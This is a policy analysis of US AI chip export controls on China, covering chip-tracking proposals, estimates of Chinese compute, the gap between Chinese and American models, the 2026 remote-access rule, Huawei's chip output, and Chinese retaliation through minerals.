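Opponents of built-in tracking worry that it could expose a customer's work or give the US government a hidden way into foreign data centres. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about such "backdoors", which Nvidia denies building. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, replies that a timed signal reveals only a chip's approximate region, and that chip companies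 already collect more sensitive operating data. This is a good answer for a tool that only checks location, but Fleet Intelligence also collects data on the chips' condition, so a foreign ministry may reasonably want to inspect the code before installing it.

Extra software can also have flaws. Lava found the chips described earlier because their owners had left another Nvidia monitoring tool open to the internet. Lava also discovered a flaw that let outsiders crash that tool, which Nvidia has since fixed. A location check needs to send much less data than a monitoring tool, so putting it in a small separate program, open to outside review, would be safer than adding it to a larger one.

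The commercial objection to tracking is that foreign customers will buy Chinese chips to avoid being watched. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues instead that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. Both effects are possible. A Malaysian company that now waits for a licence might accept tracking in return for faster approval, but the act would require tracking whether or not BIS speeds up its decisions. BIS could promise faster licences to buyers whose chips report their location and whose sites pass random inspections.

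## Measuring whether export restrictions worked

American officials restricted chip exports to limit Chinese developers' computing power, delay their most advanced models and keep AI away from China's armed forces. Judging whether the restrictions achieved each goal requires a separate measure and a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without them. For example, a counterfactual might estimate how many chips Chinese companies would have bought or how quickly their models would have improved.

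| Goal | What to measure | What to compare it with | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less compute | Chips that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad | What the same companies would have bought with no ban | Counting only the chips they own |
| Slower models | Months until a Chinese model matches an American one | The gap that China's budgets, talent and copying would have produced anyway | Judging by one impressive model |
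| Less military use | Purchases by the armed forces and their suppliers | What they would have bought and built with no ban | Assuming that a national shortage reaches the army |

A strong Chinese model does not by itself prove that the restrictions failed. Suppose a Chinese developer would match the best American model after two months if it could buy any chip, and after seven months under the restrictions. Its model will seem nearly tied with the American one when it appears, even though the restrictions delayed it by five months. A late model is also weak evidence that the restrictions worked, since the developer may have run out of money, botched a training run or moved its chips to serving customers.

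### How much compute Chinese companies have

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from about 5% to 14%, mostly because researchers count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts ownership, and estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, while Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI has also used customs records to estimate where chips are located, and by that measure about 10% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

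A third approach counts all the computing power Chinese companies can use. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds it up source by source. The table shows its figures as a running total in H100-equivalents.

| Chips counted | Running total | Share of about 20 million worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 2% |
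| Plus Huawei's chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Plus other Chinese makers' chips | 1.36 million | 7% |
| Plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Most of the disagreement comes from counting different sets of chips, as the table shows. Epoch AI's ownership estimate covers roughly the same chips as the second row, and its location estimate is close to the fourth. The last row matters most for training and serving models, because a rented chip does the same work as an owned one. But the fourth row is more relevant to an official who wants to know what China would keep if it lost access to all foreign data centres.

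The 90% confidence interval for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from how much compute China's AI companies need, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two estimates are independent, but the second author admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the match is only mildly reassuring. Rentals are the hardest part to count. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents and thinks the low end is more likely. The high end would mean that Chinese companies rented nearly every chip on the market.

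Secrecy also biases the figures. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because researchers include only the systems they can verify. If Chinese companies hide more of their clusters as restrictions tighten, the restrictions will appear to work better than they do.

### Why estimates of rented compute differ

By November 2026, estimates of the rented share of China's computing power ranged from a fifth to nearly a third. IFP put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, with about 1 million (22%) coming from foreign data centres, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). IFP attributes a further fifth to smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*.

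Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, puts the overseas share at roughly 30%, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Hutong and IFP both count use, but their shares may be of different totals. Smuggled chips make up a fifth of IFP's total. Without them, the total falls to about 3.7 million and the rented share rises to 27%, close to Hutong's figure. Hutong may have left out smuggled chips, or it may have started from a different number of rented chips.

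ChinaTalk lowered its estimate of the share of China's compute that comes from rented chips from over a third in April to about a fifth in November. The share fell because a new model raised the estimate of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rentals at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than in April. It also estimates that rented chips provide a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use to train their most advanced models, because foreign data centres have larger clusters. This share of training compute is a better starting point for judging a rule on remote access than the share of total compute.

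### What satellites show at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one way to check what China can build with its own chips. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains how Epoch AI estimated its size in November 2026. The researchers counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and inferred from that how much power the servers draw. They then used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips were inside. The four buildings with heavy cooling could draw 286 megawatts, which is between the capacity of the backup generators (230 megawatts) and that of the substation (304 megawatts).

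Three of the four were running by August. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts them at 170 megawatts of computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

That is still enough to train a large model. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, 81,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 36 days and match Grok 4's training run in six months. Colossus 2 could match Grok 4's run in under two weeks. Huawei's chips would probably take longer than H100s, since developers find its software less reliable. So Horinger is evidence that China's own chips make a big training run slow, but not that they make it impossible. It is also only one site, and provides no evidence about smuggled or rented chips.

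### How much compute did the restrictions take away?

The share of the world's AI chips that Chinese companies own has fallen, but the restrictions are only part of the reason. American companies have been buying so many chips that China's share would probably have fallen even without them. Chinese AI companies also have less to spend. The six leading ones earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Low revenue may itself be partly a result of the restrictions, since a company short of chips cannot serve many customers.

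Refused orders are better evidence, because they show what companies that could pay tried to buy. ChinaTalk reports that ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that BIS returned every application without a decision. Those chips would have raised IFP's total by almost a quarter. The true loss is probably smaller, because the companies might have asked for more chips than they needed, or might have rented fewer if they had owned these. Together with the high price of Nvidia's newest servers in China, the refused orders leave little doubt that the restrictions reduced China's supply of the best chips.

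Beijing also reduced China's chip imports. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had American approval and lacked only China's, so an evaluator should not attribute their delay to the American restrictions.

A fall in imports through one route is a poor measure of China's total supply of chips. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice and campaigns on AI risk, reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits. This suggests that enforcement can close a route. But in 2026 Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards to use for AI. These cards are intended for gaming and design and fall just under the American limits.

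### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. They take the best Chinese model's score on a set of tests and look up when an American model first reached it.

| Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and best American models (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Chinese open-weight and leading closed models (UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV) | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
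| The same comparison | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Best open-weight and best closed models, whatever their country (Epoch AI) | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The last row does not measure a gap between countries. People often quote such figures as if they did, because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

The gap between American and Chinese models can look different when measured in test scores rather than months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in spring 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Scores bunch together when a test becomes too easy for every leading model, so a difference of a few points can correspond to a lag of several months. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under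 threat as models may fall behind* reports 65 points for the best American model on another index and 47 for the best Chinese one. That index had recently changed its method, so the difference is not reliable evidence that Chinese models suddenly fell behind.

The gap in months between US and Chinese models has not grown steadily since 2022, although the United States tightened its restrictions several times. Critics can fairly say that the restrictions did not push China further behind, while supporters can fairly reply that China might have caught up without them, given its many engineers and ample electricity. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people describe China as "catching up" although evaluations over the past year have consistently found its models behind.

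### DeepSeek as evidence

That impression dates largely from January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that rivalled the best American ones and said that training had cost only $6 million. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. Many people, including Nvidia's chief executive, concluded that export restrictions had failed.

DeepSeek's success refuted the idea that Chinese developers needed American-sized budgets to build a good model, but it was a weak test of a chip ban. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) report that DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips and that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 used Western hardware. Much of that hardware was legal. In the year before the United States closed the loophole in its first rule, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 of Nvidia's H800s,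 by ChinaTalk's count, and the H800 did arithmetic as fast as an H100. When a developer does well with chips the rules allowed, its success is better evidence of a loophole and the developer's ingenuity than of what happens when a government actually withholds chips.

A stricter test would be a leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal (republished in Hindustan Times). If V5 performs well and was trained mainly on those chips, it will be far stronger evidence against the restrictions than the 2025 model was.

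### Shortages after training

Chinese developers have had more visible trouble running their models than training them. In July 2025 Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K2, which topped the global leaderboards. Within days the company acknowledged complaints that the service was very slow, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Limited compute may also explain why Chinese companies so often publish their models' weights, since foreign cloud companies can then serve customers the developers cannot.

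The problem continued. Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing Kimi K3 in July 2026, and in October it apologised for limiting use of an update. In mid-November DeepSeek restricted the length of documents its chatbot would read, to free up chips for training.

These limits show that the companies lacked compute, but American companies were also capping use in 2026, so the restrictions explain only the part of the Chinese shortage that goes beyond the worldwide one. More direct evidence comes from engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, who told the Wall Street Journal that their research had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity.

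### What the gap would be on compute alone

One counterfactual for models estimates how far China should trail given its supply of chips. The United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training AI as China. Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours would expect that difference alone to put Chinese models about 13 months behind, twice the 6.5 months they measure. IFP estimates that distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, closes roughly half of the gap. That helps Chinese developers about as much as having four times as many chips would.

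These figures fit a simple formula:

months behind = *d* × log₂(*R* ÷ *c*),

where *R* is the American advantage in compute, *c* is the number of times by which distillation multiplies China's chips, and *d* is the number of months that each doubling of compute is worth. Without distillation *c* is 1, so 13 = *d* × log₂(16) and *d* is 3.25. With *c* = 4, the gap is 3.25 × log₂(4) = 6.5 months, as observed.

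| Case | *R* | *c* | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 16 | 4 | 6.5 |
| China loses a third of its training compute | 24 | 4 | 8.4 |
| China loses half | 32 | 4 | 9.8 |
| Distillation stops | 16 | 1 | 13 |
| Distillation stops and China loses a third | 24 | 1 | 14.9 |

The formula is crude because it rests on one observation and assumes that a sudden loss of chips affects models at once. Still, it shows why the gap between models is a poor way to judge a single rule. Taking away a third of China's training compute would add about two months to a gap that has varied between 4 and 14 months. The formula also suggests that stopping distillation could matter more than stopping rentals, at least at first.

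### November 2026: effects and forecasts

The rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates its effect in "months of compute delay". The delay is six months if Chinese developers have to wait until September for the amount of compute they would otherwise have had in March. The estimate covers only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. ChinaTalk estimates that every ten percentage points of rented compute the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028.

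How much the rule stops depends on its legal scope, on how many licences BIS grants and on evasion. Suppose the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and a quarter of the rest escapes through intermediaries. The rule then stops

0.95 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 57%,

which gives a delay of about six months, the figure in ChinaTalk's title. The exclusion for recommender systems could lower it a lot. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites that Epoch AI tracks in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted most of that customer's work as recommending videos, much of the region's rented compute would escape the rule.

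A rule can slow the growth of China's compute without reducing the total, so an official who waits for the total to fall could wrongly conclude that an effective rule has failed. Before the rule, IFP expected China's total to rise from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, with 2.8 million of the 2027 total rented. If the rule stopped every rental and nothing else changed, China would still have 6 million in 2027, 30% more than in 2026.

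By early December most reports about the rule were forecasts, and some of the events that people linked to it had other causes.

| Company | What had happened | What people expected | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Its model GLM-5.5 missed a planned November release | Release in early 2027 or later | American companies' defences against distillation |
| Moonshot | It reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia | Its next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027 | The same defences |
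| Tencent | Oracle cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips | Slower training of a future Hunyuan model | Oracle acted before the rule, after American officials raised concerns |
| Alibaba | No confirmed cut | A possible reduction in its long-term data-centre target | The worldwide shortage of chips |
| ByteDance | Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would serve it | Less rented capacity | Lenders' general caution after the fall in AI shares |

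The delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is the case most easily misread as an effect of the chip rule. The rule was less than two weeks old at the end of November, and operators with existing Chinese tenants have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. It can hardly have caused the missed date, though it may well lengthen the delay. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, one person familiar with the model blamed the delay partly on safeguards against distillation.

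Moonshot's forecast has a clearer baseline because the company released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. On that pattern, Kimi K4 would appear in January 2027, and a mid-2027 release would be about six months late. However, the estimate comes from one unnamed person. The company internally expects 12 months or more between releases if it loses all overseas compute, but it was already trying to rent chips in Europe.

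Executives at Tencent and Alibaba were speaking to investors, which gave them reason to be careful, but the restrictions are also a convenient excuse if their models are late for other reasons. Both companies have stockpiles of Nvidia chips and profitable businesses to pay for more. Start-ups are more exposed to the restrictions. Benjamin Ho, a research strategist at Maybank's investment bank, told The Straits Times that Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent computing capacity from their rivals.

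The financial effects appeared sooner and were easier to observe. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Bankers were also reassessing a plan by Aolani Cloud, a Singaporean company, to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use. The financing for that plan may be the same as the $480 million loan, so an evaluator should not count both.

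South-East Asia soon had more data-centre capacity than customers, according to Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg. An empty data centre in Johor is good evidence that Chinese tenants have left or stayed away, and it would be hard for a lobbyist to invent. But it only shows what happened in one region. Middlemen might lease chips for the same tenants in Japan or Kazakhstan, as a Hutong partner suggests, in which case China would lose little computing power even though Johor lost business. Operators can also rent the idle chips to other buyers, which would make compute slightly cheaper outside China.

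### Separating the chip rule from the crackdown on distillation

In the same months, American companies were making it harder for Chinese developers to copy their models. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. A White House memorandum in April had already described such distillation as "industrial-scale campaigns" based mainly in China, according to CNAS (2026).

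The two causes can overlap in a single model. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an American model and of training Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand, Gear Live reports. Nobody has tested the accusation in court. Moonshot has said that K3's gains came from changes to the model's design, not distillation.

Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests a way to tell whether delays to Chinese models come from defences against distillation or from limits on rented chips. In *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Lin quotes his view that the defences mainly slow updates to existing models, because developers use answers copied from other models to refine a model after its main training run. The chip limits should mainly slow new flagship models, which need a large first run. On this view, late updates in the winter of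 2026 would point to the defences, and late flagship models in 2027 would point to the chip limits.

The distinction is blurring, though. Qian cites SemiAnalysis estimates that refinement will take 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute by late 2026, up from about 5% in early 2024. If Chinese developers make the same shift, a chip shortage will delay their updates too.

Comparing companies would help more. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on foreign data centres, according to the consultant Paul Triolo, while others train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese chips. All of them face the same defences against distillation. Suppose that the time between major releases rises from 6 months to 12 at companies that rented abroad, and from 6 to 8 at companies that did not. Distillation and other shared causes would account for two months of the increase, and the chip rule for the other four:

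(12 − 6) − (8 − 6) = 4 months.

Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Here they might not, because companies that lose their foreign chips will compete for domestic ones and slow everyone else down, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it is. With only a handful of companies and one or two releases each, a single failed training run could also change the estimate.

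A study of many firms could apply the same method to spending, hiring or the number of models released. Patents would be a misleading measure, because China files 69.7% of the world's AI patents, according to Stanford's figures, yet its best models trail the leading models by months.

Anthropic argues that stopping both export evasion and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. American AI companies would benefit commercially from both restrictions, so their forecasts should be treated with some caution. The formula above gives about 15 months for a similar case, so Anthropic's claim is plausible, but only if both measures work almost completely. Moonshot has reportedly responded to the defences at Anthropic and OpenAI by distilling from Google's and Meta's models.

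### Military use

The effect on China's armed forces is the hardest to measure, although it was a main justification for the restrictions. American law banned chip sales for military use in China before October 2022, but the army kept buying advanced AI chips through intermediaries and shell companies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2022). These purchases strengthened the case for restricting civilian buyers as well.

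Purchasing records give some idea of what has happened since. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, collects examples from Chinese government documents in its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). They show universities and research institutes buying restricted American hardware between July 2025 and January 2026. In one, Peking University's health science centre awarded a contract that included Nvidia networking equipment for a medical AI system. C4ADS says the university has indirect ties to the defence industry.

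Public procurement records are evidence that restricted goods still reach Chinese institutions, but they are much weaker evidence of military use. A hospital may want the equipment for medicine, and a contract award does not confirm delivery. An evaluator would also need to know how many similar purchases the restrictions prevented. The most sensitive buyers are unlikely to publish their contracts.

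A national chip shortage may barely affect China's military. A cluster of 5,000 H100s, about the size of Britain's Isambard-AI, would take roughly 0.1% of the compute IFP estimates China has, and the government could give the military first claim on it. The restrictions are more likely to affect the military indirectly. If it relies on commercial developers' models, a six-month delay at those developers would also delay the military's best tools, unless it can use an American open-weight model in the meantime.

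## Judging how long the power over chips will last: substitutes, retaliation and efficiency

American control over AI chips matters only as long as China can't make enough good chips itself, the US government is willing to put up with Chinese retaliation, and powerful AI requires a lot of compute. Any one of these conditions could fail on its own.

### What Huawei can build

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic only about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Adjusted for speed, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire predicted about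 the same percentage in December 2025, using assumptions generous to Huawei.

The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers supplied, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The remaining 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, similar to that in phones. These chips can process a user's question quickly but are poor at generating the answer, which depends on fast memory.

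CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was preparing in October to produce HBM3E, the type of memory used in the H200. Only 20 to 30% of its output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Raising this yield from 25% to 50% would double CXMT's supply without another machine, so yield is probably the best number for officials to track. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that in November no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips may therefore be too high.

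Processors are scarce too. SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer that mass-produces them on a 7-nanometre-class process, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call this capacity a more immediate constraint than design skill. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that by November 2025 the government had begun to intervene in who gets SMIC's output and was trying to put Huawei first. *华为43%，寒武11%*, a contributor's article on TMTPost, puts Huawei's share of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 43% and its rival Cambricon's at 11%. The other 13 companies would then get about 3.5% each on average. Putting Huawei first helps it grow quickly, but could leave a smaller company with a better design short of capacity.

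SMIC's overall figures are a less useful guide. Its factories ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* notes that the extra demand came mostly from supporting parts, such as power-management chips, rather than AI processors.

### Projections to 2031

Epoch AI's forecast depends mainly on assumptions about memory. It assumes that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei will get 65 to 75% of the resulting HBM. It also assumes that Nvidia will keep roughly half of the world's supply.

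| Scenario | Huawei's output (H100-equivalents a year) | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | Just under 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12 to 18 million | 12 to 18% of Nvidia's output in 2028 |

The 1% figure probably understates what Huawei could do, because it leaves out chips with slower memory. In 2026 those chips provide about 375,000 H100-equivalents, three times as much as chips with Chinese-made HBM. Huawei's published plans show no more of them through 2029, but it could change those plans if memory is short. Huawei also does better on memory speed, which matters more for inference. By that measure, its 2028 output from Chinese-made HBM would be about 3% of Nvidia's.

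By 2028 the weakness of each chip becomes a bigger part of the problem. SMIC cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, so Epoch AI expects it to remain on 5 to 7-nanometre-class processes until at least 2030, with Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's. Huawei is responding with "LogicFolding", which stacks two layers of circuits to fit more into the same area. It plans to use the technique in an Ascend chip in 2030 and to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031.

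Stacking works best with small chips, because a defect ruins a whole chip and a larger chip is more likely to have one. If 70% of phone processors of 137 square millimetres work, the same rate of defects would leave only 12% of AI processors of 800 square millimetres working. A stack needs two working processors, so if the factory can't test them before joining them, fewer than 2% of the stacks would work. Nvidia also expects to stack its circuits in 2028, on a 1.6-nanometre process.

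Morgan Stanley's forecast is much more encouraging for China. It expects the country's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 42% in 2025 to 70% by the end of the decade, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. But self-sufficiency is the domestic share of the chips China buys, so it can rise simply because imports fall, even if China ends up with fewer chips.

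### Do sales keep China dependent?

Supporters of sales, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Huawei can spend the revenue on better chips, and the programmers who have to use its chips find and help fix faults in its software. Some evidence supports this. Huawei's engineers once tried to help DeepSeek train a model on Ascend chips, but they could not complete a run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek is reportedly trying again with V5, and Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

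Opponents reply that Beijing will build its own industry whatever Washington does, and that sales only supply the chips Huawei cannot yet make. McGuire calculates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have given it more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Saif Khan of IFP told the Wall Street Journal that China might not meet domestic demand even if its chip output were five times as large.

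China's state media support both positions. Global Times' *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress* credits years of tightening controls with speeding up self-reliance. Ma (2026), in the same newspaper's *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, cites observers who think the trend is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes the controls.

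Chip sales can keep China dependent only if Beijing allows its companies to buy. In the case of the H200, Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy the chip, but they held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. Beijing wanted to encourage domestic chips and reportedly feared that H200s passing through American territory might have hidden vulnerabilities. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a report that in July Chinese officials offered to approve limited purchases for training, probably fewer than 200,000 chips in total, but wanted companies to use domestic processors for inference.

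Chinese companies clearly wanted more H200s. By the end of October, a server with eight of them cost over $900,000 in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026, so Beijing was giving up a lot of computing power to protect its own industry.

This fits the opponents' account better. Beijing let in some Nvidia chips for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and tried to reserve the large inference market for domestic suppliers. If it keeps doing so, more American licences won't make China much more dependent on American chips.

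Beijing might instead have been bargaining when it refused the slower H20. After Washington announced the H200 sales in December 2025, McGuire judged that the earlier refusal was "almost certainly" a negotiating tactic, most likely meant to win approval for better chips. In November 2026 Trump suggested that Blackwell sales might follow in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. But bargaining doesn't easily explain why state-owned data centres removed Nvidia chips they already had, or why Beijing's plan to spend $295 billion on data centres calls for at least 80% local technology.

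The test also provides little evidence about whether the first restrictions, in 2022, were a mistake. A government that has lost its supply once has good reason to refuse chips it could lose again, so Beijing might have welcomed the H200 if Washington had never cut off the H100.

The case for selling chips to China is stronger when the chips are less powerful. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. Those orders keep Chinese programmers working with Nvidia's software, and the cards are less useful than H200s for training a leading model. Officials following the dispute should therefore watch which chips Beijing lets in and what companies use them for.

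### Retaliation through minerals

China can retaliate mainly through its control of minerals. It makes about 94% of the world's permanent magnets, according to HotNews.ro's *Telefoane, mașini sau baterii. Cum poate strangula China economiile occidentale*. After China restricted rare earths in April 2025, a magnet shortage stopped Ford's plant in Chicago. China's mineral restrictions can do damage faster than US chip restrictions, because a factory may stop within weeks of losing a part, while a company that can't get new chips can keep using its old ones for years.

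Only some of China's measures have been responses to chip restrictions, so officials should not count all of them as a downside of chip policy.

| Date | Chinese measure | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | New American limits on chip technology |
| April 2025 | Controls on seven rare earths | American tariffs |
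| June 2026 | Export controls on ten American companies, including the rare-earth producer MP Materials | A Pentagon blacklist |
| November 2026 | Worldwide controls on some advanced robots and their parts | National security, according to Beijing |

The table draws on *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (Alaska Native News), *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) and *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* (The Business Times).

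In October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers installing restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or an app, and it exempts technology that is already public. The controls would put little pressure on foreigners as long as the best Chinese developers publish their models' weights, but would matter much more if those developers stopped.

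Under a tacit bargain over minerals and chips, China kept minerals flowing and the United States held off on new technology restrictions, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit*. The US remote-access rule of 16 November strained that bargain. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures a day later if Washington persisted. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Hoje Macau's *China acusa EUA de repressão tecnológica e ameaça com contramedidas* (2026).

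Beijing suspended its 2024 mineral ban during the trade truce and had not restored it by early December. It extended the suspension, but only until 27 January 2027, and the truce expires on 10 January. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that restoring controls on rare earths would end the truce, and that Xi does better to negotiate with Trump. The short extension lets Beijing negotiate while still threatening to restore the ban.

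Mineral shipments are a better guide to Chinese retaliation than threats are. Before the November rule, American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving more slowly than they had expected, although no new ban was in force. China could retaliate by delaying licences without announcing anything. Its power over minerals can also weaken, because each cut in supply gives buyers another reason to pay for mines and magnet factories elsewhere.

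### Who else pays

Other countries bear part of the cost but have little say in the policy. South Korean memory makers cannot sell HBM to China. They lose little while other customers buy all they can make, but they could lose a lot in a slump. Data centres in South-East Asia lose Chinese tenants and have to wait for licences. China's new controls on robots also apply to every country, although its dispute is mainly with the United States.

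The Netherlands could lose more if Washington tried to block LogicFolding. Stacking circuits requires machines called hybrid bonders, which American rules mostly don't control. Besi, a Dutch company, is the leading maker of one type. Chinese customers bought about 27% of what it sold in the first half of 2025, and 45% in the fourth quarter. A ban could threaten nearly half of the company's revenue. The rise is also an early, rough sign of how seriously Chinese companies are preparing to stack chips.

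Global Times predicts that Asian countries will turn to Chinese chips to escape American controls, but Huawei has few to spare. McGuire points out that the 35,000 Nvidia chips Washington planned to sell the United Arab Emirates in 2025 had half as much computing power as all the chips Huawei made in China that year. The prediction becomes more plausible if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in Epoch AI's 2030 scenario.

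### When less compute is enough

Chip restrictions also weaken as developers find ways to train equally good models with less compute. Estimates of this saving range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The table uses the 3-fold estimate and follows an ability that first appears in the largest model of its year, trained with 10²⁶ FLOP. The third column assumes H100s at 40% utilisation, and the last uses McGuire's figure that the largest training runs grow 4.2-fold a year.

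| Years later | Compute needed for the same ability (FLOP) | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Largest training run that year (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 7.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | 3.1 × 10²⁸ |

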